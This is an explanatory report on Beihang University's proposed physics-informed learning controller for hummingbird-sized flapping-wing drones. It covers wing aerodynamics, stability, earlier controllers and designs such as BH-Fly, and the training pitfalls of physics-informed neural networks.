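# Beihang University's physics-informed AI control for hummingbird-sized flapping-wing drones

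## How does a flapping-wing drone fly, and why is it hard to control?

In a November 2026 paper in the *Chinese Journal of Aeronautics*, researchers at Beihang University in Beijing proposed controlling flapping-wing micro-drones with AI that has the laws of physics built in. They want the drones to use air currents as birds and insects do.

A flapping-wing drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that uses beating wings for both lift and control. Technical papers call it a flapping-wing micro air vehicle, or FWMAV. The lightest are robotic insects, which weigh around a gram and sometimes much less. Zewe (2026), in *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers*, describes one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It weighs 1.29 grams and has hovered for ten seconds on external power, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Robot Flies With Onboard Sensors and Flight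 Control* (2026). The heaviest are bird-sized ornithopters, which mostly fly forwards and steer with a tail. MIT and the Swiss institute EPFL built one that dives and flies like a loon. It weighs a little under 300 grams, spans 60 to 100 centimetres depending on the wings fitted, and beats them about five times a second, as 张 (2026) reported in *机器人“复刻”潜鸟，没脚也能水中起飞空中翱翔*.

Hummingbird-sized drones fall between the two, at roughly 10 to 30 grams. An early example came from Xinyan Deng's group at Purdue University. The World Economic Forum's *This hummingbird robot behaves exactly like the real thing* (2019) gives its weight as 12 grams and its maximum lift as 27 grams, which leaves some lift for carrying equipment. Drones of this size that hover usually have no tail, because a tail works only when air streams past it. The wings therefore have to hold the drone up, steer it and keep it from falling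 over at the same time.

### One wingbeat

When the drone hovers, its body is nearly upright and its wings sweep back and forth in a roughly horizontal plane, a little like the hands of a swimmer treading water. The forward sweep is called the downstroke and the backward sweep is called the upstroke.

On the downstroke, each wing moves forward with its front edge raised. Its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is often around 40 degrees. An aeroplane wing at that angle would stall, meaning the air would break away from its upper surface and much of the lift would vanish. Air breaks away from a flapping wing too, but it curls up at the sharp front edge into a tight whirl, the leading-edge vortex, which stays on top of the wing as it sweeps. The low pressure inside the vortex adds a great deal of lift. Biologists call this effect delayed stall. *A Review of Design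 and Fabrication of the Bionic Flapping Wing* describes how Charles Ellington and colleagues made it visible by building an enlarged model of a hawkmoth's wing, releasing smoke along its front edge, and filming the flow with a high-speed camera while the wing flapped.

Cheng and Sun (2016), in *Wing-kinematics measurement and aerodynamics in a small insect in hovering flight*, filmed a fly with wings 1.4 millimetres long, one of the smaller insects measured, and computed the air flow around its wings. The mean lift coefficient, which expresses lift relative to the wing's area and speed, was about 1.85, several times that of a cruising aeroplane. Most of the lift came from delayed stall. The wings also came close together at the end of the stroke and then peeled apart, a motion known as clap and fling, which added about 7 percent.

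Towards the end of the downstroke, the wing slows and flips about its long axis so that the same edge leads on the way back. *A simple model of wake capture aerodynamics* describes how the flip and the reversal affect the force on the wing. The rotation itself increases the circulation, the net swirl of air around the wing on which lift depends. This rotational lift depends on timing, and a wing that flips before it reverses generally gains lift, while one that flips late loses some. The wing also has to slow down and speed up the air next to it, which makes it act as if it were heavier, an effect called added mass. When the upstroke begins, the wing runs into air it has just stirred up. This is wake capture, and it briefly but abruptly changes the force at the start of each half-stroke.

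Lift also takes time to build up. When a wing starts suddenly, it leaves a vortex behind at its rear edge, and the air moving around that vortex opposes the wing's own circulation until the wing has moved far enough away. *Bridging Biology and Engineering* describes this delay, called the Wagner effect, as a basic feature of flapping flight. In the first few milliseconds of a half-stroke, the wake from the previous half-stroke can add force while the new starting vortex reduces it, and the net effect depends on how the wing moved just before. The upstroke mirrors the downstroke and produces a similar share of the lift.

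### Estimating the force on the wing

A designer who wants a quick estimate can treat the wing, at every instant, as though it had always been moving at its present speed and angle. This is the quasi-steady model. For lift it reads

L = ½ρU²SC(α)

where L is the lift, ρ the density of the air, U the speed of the wing through the air, S the wing's area, and C(α) the lift coefficient at the angle of attack α. Engineers usually obtain C from an enlarged mechanical wing or from flow simulations, so some of the lift from the leading-edge vortex is already in the number.

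An imaginary hummingbird-sized drone has wings 9 centimetres long and 3 centimetres from front to back (the chord). Each wing sweeps through 160 degrees and beats 22 times a second. During each beat, which lasts about 45 milliseconds, the wingtip travels 25 centimetres forward and 25 centimetres back, at a mean speed of about 11 metres a second. The inner parts of the wing move more slowly, and for a rectangular wing the square of the speed, averaged along its length, is a third of the value at the tip. With a lift coefficient of 1.5, the formula gives about 0.1 newtons of lift per wing, so the pair could hold up about 20 grams.

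The same figures give the Reynolds number, which compares the inertia of moving air with the damping effect of its viscosity. It is speed times chord divided by the air's kinematic viscosity (about 0.000015 square metres per second). At the tip of this wing it is about 22,000, while an airliner's wing reaches tens of millions. Cheng and Sun's fly had a Reynolds number of about 40, but they used the mean speed of the whole wing. Calculated that way, the drone's would be nearer 13,000.

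Conventional aircraft perform worse as this number falls. In *Insect-inspired passive mechanisms in hovering flapping wing micro air vehicles*, Hao and Wu attribute the losses of small fixed wings and rotors to viscous forces, and see the unsteady flow of flapping wings as a way to avoid them. The smallest fliers avoid them only partly. The fly produced 0.7 units of lift per unit of drag, compared with 1 to 1.2 for larger insects. A hummingbird-sized drone is much larger than a fly, and its problems come more from the lasting effects of earlier air motion than from viscosity.

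The quasi-steady formula uses only the wing's present speed and angle, but the real forces also depend on how the wing and the air have just been moving, which is the subject of unsteady aerodynamics. In *A Deep Inverse-Mapping Model for a Flapping Robotic Wing*, Sharvit, Karl and Beatus (2025) write that the formula omits the vortices around the wing, the wing's encounter with its own earlier flow, and the way a bending wing and the air push on each other. They note that it loses accuracy within a wingbeat, so researchers mostly use it for averages over whole beats. Earlier work by Bayiz and Cheng (2021), whose data Sharvit and colleagues reused, gives some idea of how much past motion matters. Their network, trained on 548 different wing motions, predicted the force accurately from the preceding half wingbeat of movement, or about 23 milliseconds for the imaginary drone.

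Engineers can compute the whole flow by solving the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, on a fine grid. This is the standard method for studying insect flight, but it is far too slow for a drone's controller, which needs the result before the next wingbeat.

### Steering without a tail

The controller is the program that turns sensor readings into wing commands many times a second. On a tailless drone, it has to produce three turning forces, or torques, by making small changes to the wing motion.

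Roll, a tilt to the left or right, comes from unequal strokes. If the right wing sweeps through 176 degrees and the left through 160 at the same beat rate, the right wing moves 10 percent faster and, by the quasi-steady formula, makes 21 percent more lift, so the drone rolls to the left. For pitch, a tilt forwards or backwards, the controller shifts the middle of both strokes. Lift ahead of the centre of mass raises the nose, and lift behind it lowers the nose. Yaw, a turn about the vertical axis, needs different drag on the two sides. One wing can sweep forward quickly and return slowly while the other does the reverse, or the wings can meet the air at different angles on the two half-strokes. To move horizontally, the drone tilts its whole body so that part of the lift pulls it along, as a helicopter does.

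These commands interfere with one another because they all act through the same two wings. In the roll example, the longer right stroke also raises total lift by about 10 percent, so the drone climbs as it rolls unless the controller shortens the left stroke. Some designers have looked for other parts of the drone to use for control. Wu, Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Design of a hover-capable flapping wing micro air vehicle*, coupled the wings' movement with that of an abdomen and judged the combination more efficient.

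Even with perfect commands, a drone has to keep itself upright, and hovering on flapping wings is unstable for most designs. Suppose the imaginary drone starts to drift forward at 2 metres a second. The wingtip now meets the air at 13 metres a second on the forward sweep and at 9 on the way back. Aerodynamic force grows with the square of speed, so the forward sweep produces about twice the force of the return. Total lift rises by only about 3 percent, but the drag of the two sweeps no longer cancels out as it does when the drone hovers in still air. This leaves a net backward push equal to more than a third of the ordinary drag on a half-stroke. The push acts at the wings, which sit above the centre of mass, so it tips the body backwards. The lift tilts back with the body, the drone slows and begins to drift the other way, and the push reverses. By then the body has tilted too far, and each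 swing is larger than the last.

Animals deal with this through fast reflexes. Z. Jane Wang, a physicist at Cornell University, found in simulations that fruit flies sense their body orientation at every wingbeat, about once every 4 milliseconds. The engineer Sameh Eisa told Physics World that an insect or a hummingbird could keep hovering by continually adjusting its flapping in response to just one sensed quantity related to its altitude. This is a theory of how animals might hover, and a drone carrying a payload to a destination has to regulate more than its height.

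Recent work has made it less certain how general this instability is. Earlier work found that nearly every insect studied was unstable without feedback. *New understanding of insect flight points way to stable flapping-wing robots* (Nutt, 2026) reports on a newer model by Wang and Owen Wetherbee that lets five properties vary freely: the ratio of wing mass to body mass, the weight carried per area of wing, the position of the wing hinge, the beat frequency and the stroke amplitude. Many of the resulting fliers, including shapes that no known insect has, steadied themselves. Two formulas mark the boundary between stable and unstable fliers. The result is computational, and Wang offers it as a route for designers "in principle", but at least one machine has been reported to show similar stability. AlphaGalileo's *An Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Micro Aerial Vehicle Inspired by Tumblers* announced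 an insect-scale robot that rights itself in flight without any control.

An older analysis, *The effects of wing inertial forces and mean stroke angle* (2023), argues for stability differently, treating the insect's body as a pendulum hanging from its wing hinges. The body's weight turns it one way, and a lopsided stroke produces an average air force that turns it the other. The predicted resting angles agreed with those of five real species, and a flapping device with one degree of freedom behaved as expected. However, the device could only rotate, not drift, so the experiment could not show how drifting builds up into tipping. Even a drone that stays upright by itself needs a controller to hold its position in wind.

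### Averaging over a wingbeat

Most existing controllers avoid the details of the wingbeat altogether. The designer takes the force F(t) over one beat of length T and replaces it with its mean,

F̄ = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt

and then treats the drone as a single rigid body under that steady force. Next comes linearisation: close to a hover, the designer assumes that a small tilt or a small change of stroke has a proportionally small effect. What remains is a standard problem. The controller reads the tilt and the rate of turn, multiplies each by a fixed number, adds the results, and alters the strokes accordingly. As Sharvit and colleagues describe current practice, each axis has its own linear controller of this kind, and people tune the numbers by hand. It has made stable flight and quick manoeuvres possible, and they suspect that it also keeps drones from using their full capability.

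Averaging works if the body barely moves during a wingbeat. *Flapping Wings Amplify Pitch Stability* (2026) gives the usual conditions, which are that the wings should be light and should beat at least ten times as fast as the body naturally oscillates. The factor of ten comes from work on helicopters. At 265 beats a second, Cheng and Sun's fly would meet the frequency condition even if its body swayed 26 times a second. The imaginary drone would meet it only if its body swayed less than about 2.2 times a second, and an ornithopter beating five times a second only if it swayed less than once every two seconds. Hummingbird-sized drones fall between the fly and the ornithopter, and one turning at 200 degrees a second, which is not extreme for a small machine in trouble, rotates 9 degrees during a single beat.

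Wing weight also causes measurement errors. An insect's wings make up less than 5 percent of its body mass, but those of birds, bats and ornithopters of similar size make up 10 to 15 percent. With wings that heavy, the centre of mass and the body's resistance to turning change noticeably during each beat. *Flapping Wings Amplify Pitch Stability* cites a wind-tunnel study of bats that compared two estimates of the animal's acceleration, one that included the moving wings and one from a fixed point on the body. At low speeds the two were completely out of phase. An accelerometer on the body of a comparable drone would therefore largely measure the body's own shaking.

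Even though hovering insects have light wings, the forces from swinging them back and forth are generally larger than the aerodynamic forces, according to calculations in *The effects of wing inertial forces and mean stroke angle*. These forces average out to zero over a regular wingbeat, so the simple model can omit them, but the same analysis found that they still affect the angle of the body.

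Butterflies break the rule more clearly because they beat their large wings slowly and their bodies bob up and down with every stroke. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A 26-Gram Butterfly-Inspired Robot Achieving Autonomous Tailless Flight*, built a robot of this type that weighs about as much as a hummingbird-sized drone. Most tailless drones beat their wings fast enough to avoid this bobbing. Whether averaging is safe therefore depends at least as much on how a drone flaps as on how much it weighs.

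Flexible wings also make the air forces harder to predict. Drone wings are thin films on light frames, and they bend and twist under load. The twist changes the angle of attack, which changes the air force, which in turn changes the twist. A lift coefficient measured on a rigid wing therefore no longer applies, and one measured on a flexible wing holds only near the beat rate and speed at which it was measured. Zhang, Guo and colleagues note in *Efficient prediction of aerodynamic characteristics of flexible flapping wings* that little research has dealt with predicting the aerodynamics of such wings early in design. In *Research on motion damping of insect-like aircraft for longitudinal flight dynamics analysis*, Chen (2026) tried to simplify the prediction of damping, which is how strongly the air resists when the drone moves or pitches. The method approximates the bent wing as a row of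 rigid slices, each twisted a little further than its neighbour, and Chen checked the results in a wind tunnel and on a turntable. It is intended for the design stage and is quicker than detailed simulation.

A gust with a headwind of 2 metres a second produces the same lopsided forces on a drone as the drift in the earlier example, but with less warning, and it can arrive in the middle of a stroke. The wind carries the air 9 centimetres, a full wing length, in one 45-millisecond beat, so the wing can begin a beat in one flow and finish it in another. The wind also shifts the wake, which alters wake capture. A controller based on averages detects the gust only after the body has started to move. *扑翼/扑旋翼微型飞行器系统建模与控制方法研究进展* (2025), a Chinese-language review of modelling and control methods, still lists the aerodynamics of flexible wings and the suppression of unsteady disturbances among the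 field's challenges.

### Controllers that learn

Machine learning can produce all or part of a controller without anyone having to write down every force. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Training changes those values step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples or achieve some goal. Evaluating a trained network can be very fast, so it can replace a calculation that would take too long in flight.

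Sharvit and colleagues trained a network to calculate the wing motion needed to produce a desired force. The controller of a quadcopter, the common drone with four propellers, can easily calculate how fast to spin a propeller for a given thrust, but there is no simple way to calculate which flapping motion will produce a given force. To collect data, the researchers mounted a motor-driven wing on a stand and measured its force with sensors and its three angles of movement with two high-speed cameras. The network's median error on the test data was 11 percent lower than that of more complex networks, and it ran fast enough to be practical on board. The wing stayed on its stand throughout, so the network was not tested with a moving body or in gusts.

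A network can also handle all of the control by copying an expert, which is called imitation learning. K. C. and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Imitation Learning for a Flapping Wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, did this for a simulated drone modelled on the monarch butterfly, whose large, slow wings rule out averaging. They computed the best wing movements for many situations in advance, because doing so in flight would take far too long, and then trained a network to reproduce them. Plain copying tends to fail because small errors carry the drone into situations that the examples did not cover. K. C. and Lee therefore constrained the network's values to guarantee that a drone exactly on course receives no correction. With this constraint, they stabilised the simulated drone in all directions without averaging or linearising.

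A reinforcement learning controller learns without an expert by trying actions, receiving a score for how well they serve a stated goal, and gradually coming to prefer those that score highly. *Autonomous navigation system for flapping wing aerial vehicle based on event-trigger planner* (2025) used reinforcement learning to navigate unknown surroundings with a stereo camera, and tested the system in real flight. Because an untrained controller crashes constantly, most trials take place in simulation, and the simulator needs a formula for the force on the wing. Fast formulas are usually quasi-steady, and their gaps are one reason for the interest in physics-informed learning, in which known physical laws shape the model, its training or both. Imitation learning from simulated flights has the same weakness. K. C. and Lee simulated their butterfly with quasi-steady forces, so the examples that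 trained its network contained no wake capture.

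## What did the Beihang researchers propose, and what are such drones for?

The November 2026 proposal combines a physics-informed learning controller with the use of air currents. This report can give no simulation or flight results for it. Several groups at Beihang had already published work on the bodies and wings of flapping-wing drones and on how the drones respond to gusts. Those papers provide background to the proposal but no evidence about the new controller.

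Using the wind is harder than withstanding it. If a drone is flying towards a target at 3 metres a second when a tailwind of 2 metres a second arrives, a controller that treats the wind as a disturbance tilts the drone back to hold its set speed, wasting the push. A better controller would let the drone speed up or flap less hard, but it would first have to determine that the wind is blowing the right way and is likely to last.

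The nearest earlier work from Beihang is about withstanding gusts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Guided Bio-Inspired Active Flow Control of a Flapping-Wing Drone*, Hussain, Messaoudi and colleagues, who work at Beihang and at universities in Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, combined reinforcement learning with a mechanism from birds of prey. Falcons and other raptors steady themselves in gusts by deflecting their covert feathers, the short feathers that cover the bases of the long flight feathers. The researchers modeled their design on the peregrine and aimed to suppress disturbances in real time. The November aim would need a different score during training, because a controller rewarded only for steadiness will not learn to save energy by drifting with a helpful wind.

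A controller can also work without a physical model. Sameh Eisa's group at the University of Cincinnati uses extremum seeking, in which the drone wobbles slightly on purpose. As DroneXL (2025) explains, the wobble lets the system measure how small changes affect its performance and correct its flight. The method needs no formula for wake capture or bending wings. However, it has to try a change to find out whether it helps, and a short gust may be over by then. A good physical model could predict the effect in advance.

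### BH-Fly

The drone can respond to a gust only as fast as its body can turn, however good the controller is. Jianghao Wu's group, in Beihang's School of Transportation Science and Engineering, worked on this problem with BH-Fly, the drone with a movable abdomen. The design appeared in the April 2026 issue of the *Chinese Journal of Aeronautics*, which also published the November proposal. BH-Fly weighs 32.5 grams, has a wingspan of 22 centimetres and can hover for more than five minutes on its own batteries.

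Wu and colleagues argue that steering with the wings alone gives too little torque for agile flight. In BH-Fly, a linkage turns the abdomen and the wing roots together. Turning the wing roots changes the air forces on the wings, and swinging the abdomen moves the centre of mass out of line with the lift, so the lift produces additional torque.

BH-Fly's maximum torque was 6.3 newton-millimetres in pitch and 7.8 in roll. (One newton-millimetre is the turning effect of a one-newton force acting one millimetre from the pivot.) Wu and colleagues report that these figures are 26 and 56 percent higher than those of existing hovering drones, which implies that the earlier machines managed about 5 newton-millimetres in both pitch and roll. BH-Fly weighs 0.32 newtons, so its maximum roll torque is the same as if lift equal to its weight acted about 24 millimetres to one side of its centre of mass.

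To find out how fast BH-Fly could turn, the researchers put it on a gimbal, a frame that holds a drone in place but lets it rotate. It reached a roll rate of 35.48 radians a second, or about 2,030 degrees a second, and an angular acceleration of 175.47 radians per second squared. They report that it can turn through 360 degrees in 0.18 seconds, or about four wingbeats. This figure assumes that the drone is already rolling at its peak rate when the turn begins, because a full turn of 2π radians divided by 35.48 radians a second is 0.177 seconds.

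A full roll from rest takes longer, about 0.28 seconds. At full acceleration, BH-Fly reaches its peak rate in 0.20 seconds, after rolling 206 degrees, and covers the remaining 154 degrees in another 0.08 seconds. If the drone also has to stop at the end, and can brake as hard as it accelerates, the roll takes about 0.38 seconds, or eight wingbeats. With only 5 newton-millimetres of roll torque, the same body would need at least 0.33 seconds to roll once from rest without stopping, so the 56 percent gain in torque shortens that roll by roughly a sixth.

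BH-Fly is still very agile. Wu and colleagues found that its peak roll rate and acceleration matched those of real hummingbirds when converted into dimensionless numbers, which allow comparison between fliers of different sizes. But a drone on a gimbal cannot fall or drift. In free flight, a drone that rolls upside down points its lift sideways and then downwards, and the controller has to recover the lost height and position afterwards.

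This agility also undermines the averaging over each wingbeat that most controllers rely on. BH-Fly beats its wings four times in 0.18 seconds, or about 22 times a second, so at its peak rate it rolls roughly 90 degrees during a single beat.

### Predicting the force on a bending wing

A controller that does not average needs another fast way to predict forces that still accounts for the wing's recent motion. Zhang, Wu and colleagues, working with partners at the Beijing Institute of Technology and a national laboratory, developed a method that lies between the quasi-steady formula and a full simulation of the flow. They intended it for early design, not for use in flight.

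It is a version of the unsteady panel method. The engineer divides the wing's surface into small panels and assigns each one a swirl of air of unknown strength. Because air cannot pass through the wing, each panel provides one equation. Solving the equations together gives the strength of every swirl, and from those the pressure on every panel. The wing then moves through a fraction of a beat, leaving a new row of swirls behind its rear edge, and the calculation repeats.

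The old swirls remain in the calculation, so the force on the wing depends on its past motion, and the method can reproduce the slow build-up of lift after a sudden start. It also needs much less computation than a full simulation, because a few hundred panels replace what may be millions of grid cells. The main weakness is that the basic method ignores viscosity. Much of a flapping wing's lift comes from a leading-edge vortex, which the method doesn't produce unless the engineer adds a rule for it.

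Zhang and colleagues also had to describe how the wing bends, so they approximated the bent film as part of a cone. A thin film can curl into a cone without stretching, as a sheet of paper can, so a few numbers are enough to describe the whole surface.

They then used the method to study steering. Their drone steers by deflecting the root vein, the spar at the inner end of each wing. In the standard case, the roll, pitch and yaw torques all changed in proportion to the deflection, which suits a simple linear controller. When the film was too tight, the torques shrank or even reversed. A reversal in flight would be dangerous. If the drone tipped left, the controller would command a roll to the right, but the wings would roll the drone further left, and the controller would respond with a larger command. A fairly slack film was also more efficient, as long as it still produced enough lift.

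The commands also interfered with one another. Commanding pitch and yaw together produced an additional roll torque, which was significantly greater than the other two side effects of this kind. A controller whose model includes the effect can cancel it with an opposite roll command. If each axis has a separate controller, the roll controller can only react once the drone has started to tip.

### Leaving some of the control to the wing

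A drone's structure can provide some of its control. Hao and Wu reviewed passive mechanisms that do this, which rely on the natural dynamics of the wing and body rather than a program or an extra power source. They see these mechanisms as a way to fit propulsion, actuation and control into a very small space.

The flip at the end of each half-stroke is a good example. A flexible hinge can let the wing rotate about its long axis without a separate motor. The main motor only sweeps the wing back and forth. When the sweep reverses, inertia and air pressure swing the rear of the wing over, and the hinge or a stop limits how far it goes. This saves the weight of an extra motor for each wing and gives the controller one less thing to command.

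Flapping can also slow an unwanted turn without input from the controller. Suppose the imaginary 20-gram drone is yawing left at 10 radians a second. Its wings sweep at an average of about 123 radians a second relative to the body. On the forward sweep, the right wing moves through the air at 133 radians a second and the left wing at 113. On the return sweep, these speeds are reversed. The faster wing has nearly 40 percent more drag than the slower one. On both sweeps, this difference pushes the body back to the right, and the push grows as the drone turns faster.

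Springs could save energy in a similar way. The motor has to speed up and stop each wing twice in every beat. If each of the imaginary drone's wings weighs 0.3 grams and sweeps smoothly, its kinetic energy peaks at about 0.015 joules, 44 times a second. Without a spring, the motor could use up to 0.66 watts per wing just to supply this energy, though drag does some of the braking and reduces the waste. A spring at the wing root stores energy as the wing slows down and returns it on the next half-stroke.

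Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Elastic Energy Storage Mechanism in Hovering Animal Flight* that researchers have not agreed on whether small flying animals use elastic storage to save energy, or how they would do so. The paper, also from Wu's school, proposes a way to assess an animal's capacity for elastic storage from the amplitude and frequency of its wingbeat, since a given wing's kinetic energy grows with the square of each. Another team, which includes Huichao Deng and Xilun Ding, has applied elastic storage to a machine. In *Lift system optimization for hover-capable flapping wing micro air vehicle*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues based a lift system on the hummingbird and placed elastic elements at the wing roots to improve its aerodynamic performance.

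Mingjing Qi's group, in Beihang's School of Energy and Power Engineering, works on related problems. *Bio-inspired passive design of flapping-wing micro air vehicles* (Yang and Qi, 2025) appeared in the same journal as BH-Fly and the November proposal. The group has also studied much smaller drones. Its article in *Joule*, announced in Beihang University's *Professor Qi Mingjing's team provides forward-looking perspectives on sustainable untethered flight* (2025), covers the energy, power and actuation systems that gram-scale drones would need for sustained flight without a cable. Another Beihang review, in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, covers passive mechanisms in insects and open questions in the mechanics of insect flight (Beihang University, *Wisdom Born of Wings*, 2025).

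Passive mechanisms are a drawback for a drone flying in changing winds. A hinge that flips the wing on time at 22 beats a second may flip it late at 26, or when a gust changes the load on the wing, and the controller usually cannot adjust the hinge in flight. A spring also works best near one beat frequency. Any learned controller must handle the combined behaviour of the wing, hinge and spring, which a physical model that treats the wing as rigid will mispredict.

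### Intended uses

A Chinese-language review on Beihang's research site, *A review of aerodynamic design for hover-capable flapping-wing micro air vehicles*, lists disaster rescue, emergency response and environmental monitoring as possible uses. Hovering is useful in all three because it lets a drone look through a gap in a collapsed building or hold a sensor in one spot. A 30-gram drone also does little damage if it hits someone. According to the review, these drones are also hard to detect.

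It also reports that artificial flapping wings still lag well behind those of animals in force and efficiency, which reduces both flight time and payload. As an example based on BH-Fly's hovering time, a drone that flew for five minutes at 3 metres a second could go 450 metres out and return. That may be enough to search one building, but environmental monitoring often takes hours. Using air currents to save energy would therefore be particularly useful for monitoring, if a drone this small can do it.

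The same qualities are useful to armed forces. *Flapping rotary wing* (2024), a review on Beihang's research site, covers a related layout in which the wings flap and also turn around a central shaft like a rotor. It suggests research that would "boost its application in military and civilian fields". The abstract of the BH-Fly paper mentions no military or civilian applications.

Descriptions of drones from elsewhere are more specific about their uses. DroneXL reports that the Cincinnati group works on flapping wings because their efficient flight can be scaled down for covert surveillance. EurAsian Times' *A Bird, Plane Or Drone?* describes the Small Falcon, a larger, bird-like Chinese drone that flew in a test in Xi'an. Its crank mechanism stretches and folds the wings as a bird does. Chinese media saw military and civilian potential in it, and an expert considered it ideal for reconnaissance.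 A drone used for such work has to look like an animal as well as fly like one, so an external camera or antenna is a problem because it spoils the disguise and adds weight.

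## How can the laws of physics be built into a learning system?

"Physics-informed" describes several different designs. In one, training penalises a neural network whenever its output breaks a physical equation. In another, the network's structure rules out some physically impossible answers. A designer can also rely mainly on an ordinary physical model and train a network only to correct it, or train the controller in a simulator whose equations can be used to calculate how each command changes the rest of the flight. Some systems combine these designs. Each needs different data and fails differently, so the label alone is a poor guide to how well a controller will fly.

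### A penalty for breaking the equations

Suppose a designer wants to know how much lift the imaginary 20-gram drone produces, but has only a recording of its height and wing movements. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, can estimate the lift without a force sensor. One network gives the drone's height at any moment, and another gives the lift from the recent movement of the wings. Newton's second law links their outputs, because the drone's mass times its upward acceleration must equal its lift minus its weight.

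Training adjusts both networks to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

L = L_data + λL_physics

L_data is the mean squared difference between the predicted heights and the measured ones. L_physics is the mean squared violation of the drone's equation of motion,

L_physics = (1/N) Σ (maᵢ − Fᵢ + mg)²

where m is the drone's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, N the number of moments at which the program checks the equation, and aᵢ and Fᵢ the acceleration and lift at each of those moments. The program gets the acceleration by differentiating the height network twice. Checking the equation takes no measurement, so the program can do it many times between one height reading and the next. A complete version would have six equations, three for the drone's movement and three for its rotation.

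The weight λ sets how much violating the equation counts relative to missing a sensor reading. If λ is too small, the height curve follows the sensor noise, and differentiating the curve twice amplifies that noise until the lift estimate is useless. If λ is too large, the networks can satisfy the equation without fitting the readings. A hovering drone obeys the equation perfectly, so the networks could reduce L_physics to zero by outputting a constant height and a lift equal to the weight, whatever the drone actually did.

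The choice of units alone can upset the balance. For a 20-gram drone, an error of 0.01 newtons in the lift corresponds to an error of 0.5 metres per second squared in the acceleration. The squares of those numbers are 0.0001 and 0.25, so writing the equation in terms of acceleration instead of force makes the penalty 2,500 times as large without changing the physics. One remedy, used in *Finite basis physics-informed neural networks with hard constraints for viscous fluid flow* (2026), is to rescale the quantities and then let the program adjust the weights during training. A simpler one is to try several values of λ and keep whichever gives the best predictions for flights left out of the training.

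Poor weighting can produce networks that fit the measurements but violate conservation laws, according to the review *Beyond Data-Driven* (2026). Better weighting cannot solve everything, because it balances the sizes of the terms without changing their directions, as *Per-Loss Adapters for Gradient Conflict in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out. If fitting the heights better requires raising some value in the network and satisfying the equation requires lowering it, changing λ only changes which requirement is favored.

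Yao, Fu and Ma (2026), in *A physics-informed neural network-based method for aircraft nonlinear aerodynamic parameter identification*, applied the method to an ordinary aircraft in hard manoeuvres at high angles of attack. They put the aircraft's equations of motion into the loss and used the network to identify the drag, lift and pitching-moment coefficients from simulated flights with 2 percent measurement noise. The mean absolute errors were 0.0075 for drag, 0.0092 for lift and 0.0043 for pitching moment. The normalised errors were 4.4, 6.7 and 8.5 percent, so the pitching moment was proportionally the least accurate despite having the smallest absolute error. That would be a problem for a tailless drone, which tips over by pitching. The test was also easier than real flapping flight, because a simulated aircraft follows its equations of motion exactly, while a real flapping drone has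 wings heavy enough to shift its centre of mass during every beat.

Sundar, Lucor and Sarkar (2025), in *Sequential learning based PINNs to overcome temporal domain complexities in unsteady flow*, came closer to a flapping wing. They simulated a rigid, elliptical wing section moving up and down in a two-dimensional stream, and gave their networks snapshots of the air's velocity only twice per cycle. The networks had to fill in the flow between snapshots. For one component of the velocity, simple interpolation was wrong by 105 percent and a plain neural network by 70 percent. The same network with the Navier–Stokes equations in its loss was wrong by 11 percent. (The absolute error printed for the plain network is far too small to match its 70 percent and looks like a slipped decimal point, since the paper's other measure of fit agrees with the larger figure.)

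The PINN also recovered the pressure, which was not in its training data and which designers need to calculate the force on the wing. Its accuracy depended heavily on how often the program checked the equations. When the checks were a tenth of a cycle apart or more, the average pressure error was over 50 percent. The error fell sharply at intervals of a twentieth of a cycle, and intervals shorter than a fortieth brought little further improvement.

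### Low loss, wrong answer

PINNs can be hard to train, and a small loss does not always mean the solution is correct. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021) made the problem widely known. The standard example is the convection equation, which describes a pattern moving at constant speed without changing shape. A PINN solves it easily at low speeds, but at high speeds it often outputs zero almost everywhere, even though its loss has become small.

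In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute failed training to rounding errors, which trigger the training program's stopping test too early. They trained networks from 2,000 random starting points with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and every one failed. When they switched a failed network to 64-bit numbers and continued training, the error fell steeply. They found no barrier of higher loss between the poor solution and the right one, although researchers had at first believed that such a barrier caused training to get stuck.

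Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, showed that 64-bit numbers can fail too. On the wave equation, a 64-bit network succeeded when the program checked the equation at 10,201 points but failed when it checked only 144. The failed network satisfied the equation at those 144 points and violated it in between. When Andersen and Matsubara added a penalty on how steeply the violation changes around each point, the network succeeded with the same 144 points. They still got their best results by combining this penalty with 64-bit numbers, and they agree that precision was the real obstacle for one of the four standard test equations. *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* (November 2026) also states in its subtitle that 64-bit precision and better optimisation methods are not enough.

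These failures concern equations for patterns that spread through space and time, such as flows. A drone's equation of motion is probably easier, because the acceleration at each moment depends on the forces at that moment and nothing has to travel across a grid. In either case, the designer can easily detect memorisation of the check points by evaluating the equation at new points and seeing whether the violation is much larger there.

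That test can't detect an error in the equation itself. Suppose someone fits a 1-gram camera to the imaginary drone and forgets to update m. The PINN will estimate the lift in a hover at 0.196 newtons when it is really 0.206, and the loss will look normal because the lower figure satisfies the equation with the old mass.

McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, measured how hard such errors are to detect. They trained networks to compute the flow in a box with a sliding lid, using a wrong coefficient in the flow equation. In the faster of their two flows, coefficients that were off by 5 to 100 percent changed the solution by 26 to 71 percent. The loss stayed within the range produced by networks trained with the correct coefficient.

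They also propose a check in which the designer keeps the trained network fixed and calculates which value of the coefficient best fits its output. This takes a single evaluation. On Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid motion, the check caught every error of 2 percent or more and raised a false alarm for 3 of 300 correct networks. But it recovers only the value used in training. It would catch a typing error in the drone's mass but miss the forgotten camera, because the program and the documents would both list the mass as 20 grams.

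Sharvit and colleagues consider solving the Navier–Stokes equations too slow to be practical for control in flight, and a PINN does not remove this problem. As *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (2026) explains, a PINN learns the solution to one particular problem, so it must be retrained for each new wing motion. Sundar and colleagues allowed 1.5 million training steps for each model, and they concede that conventional solvers are still better for computing a flow from known conditions. PINNs do better at inferring unmeasured quantities, such as pressure, from scarce measurements.

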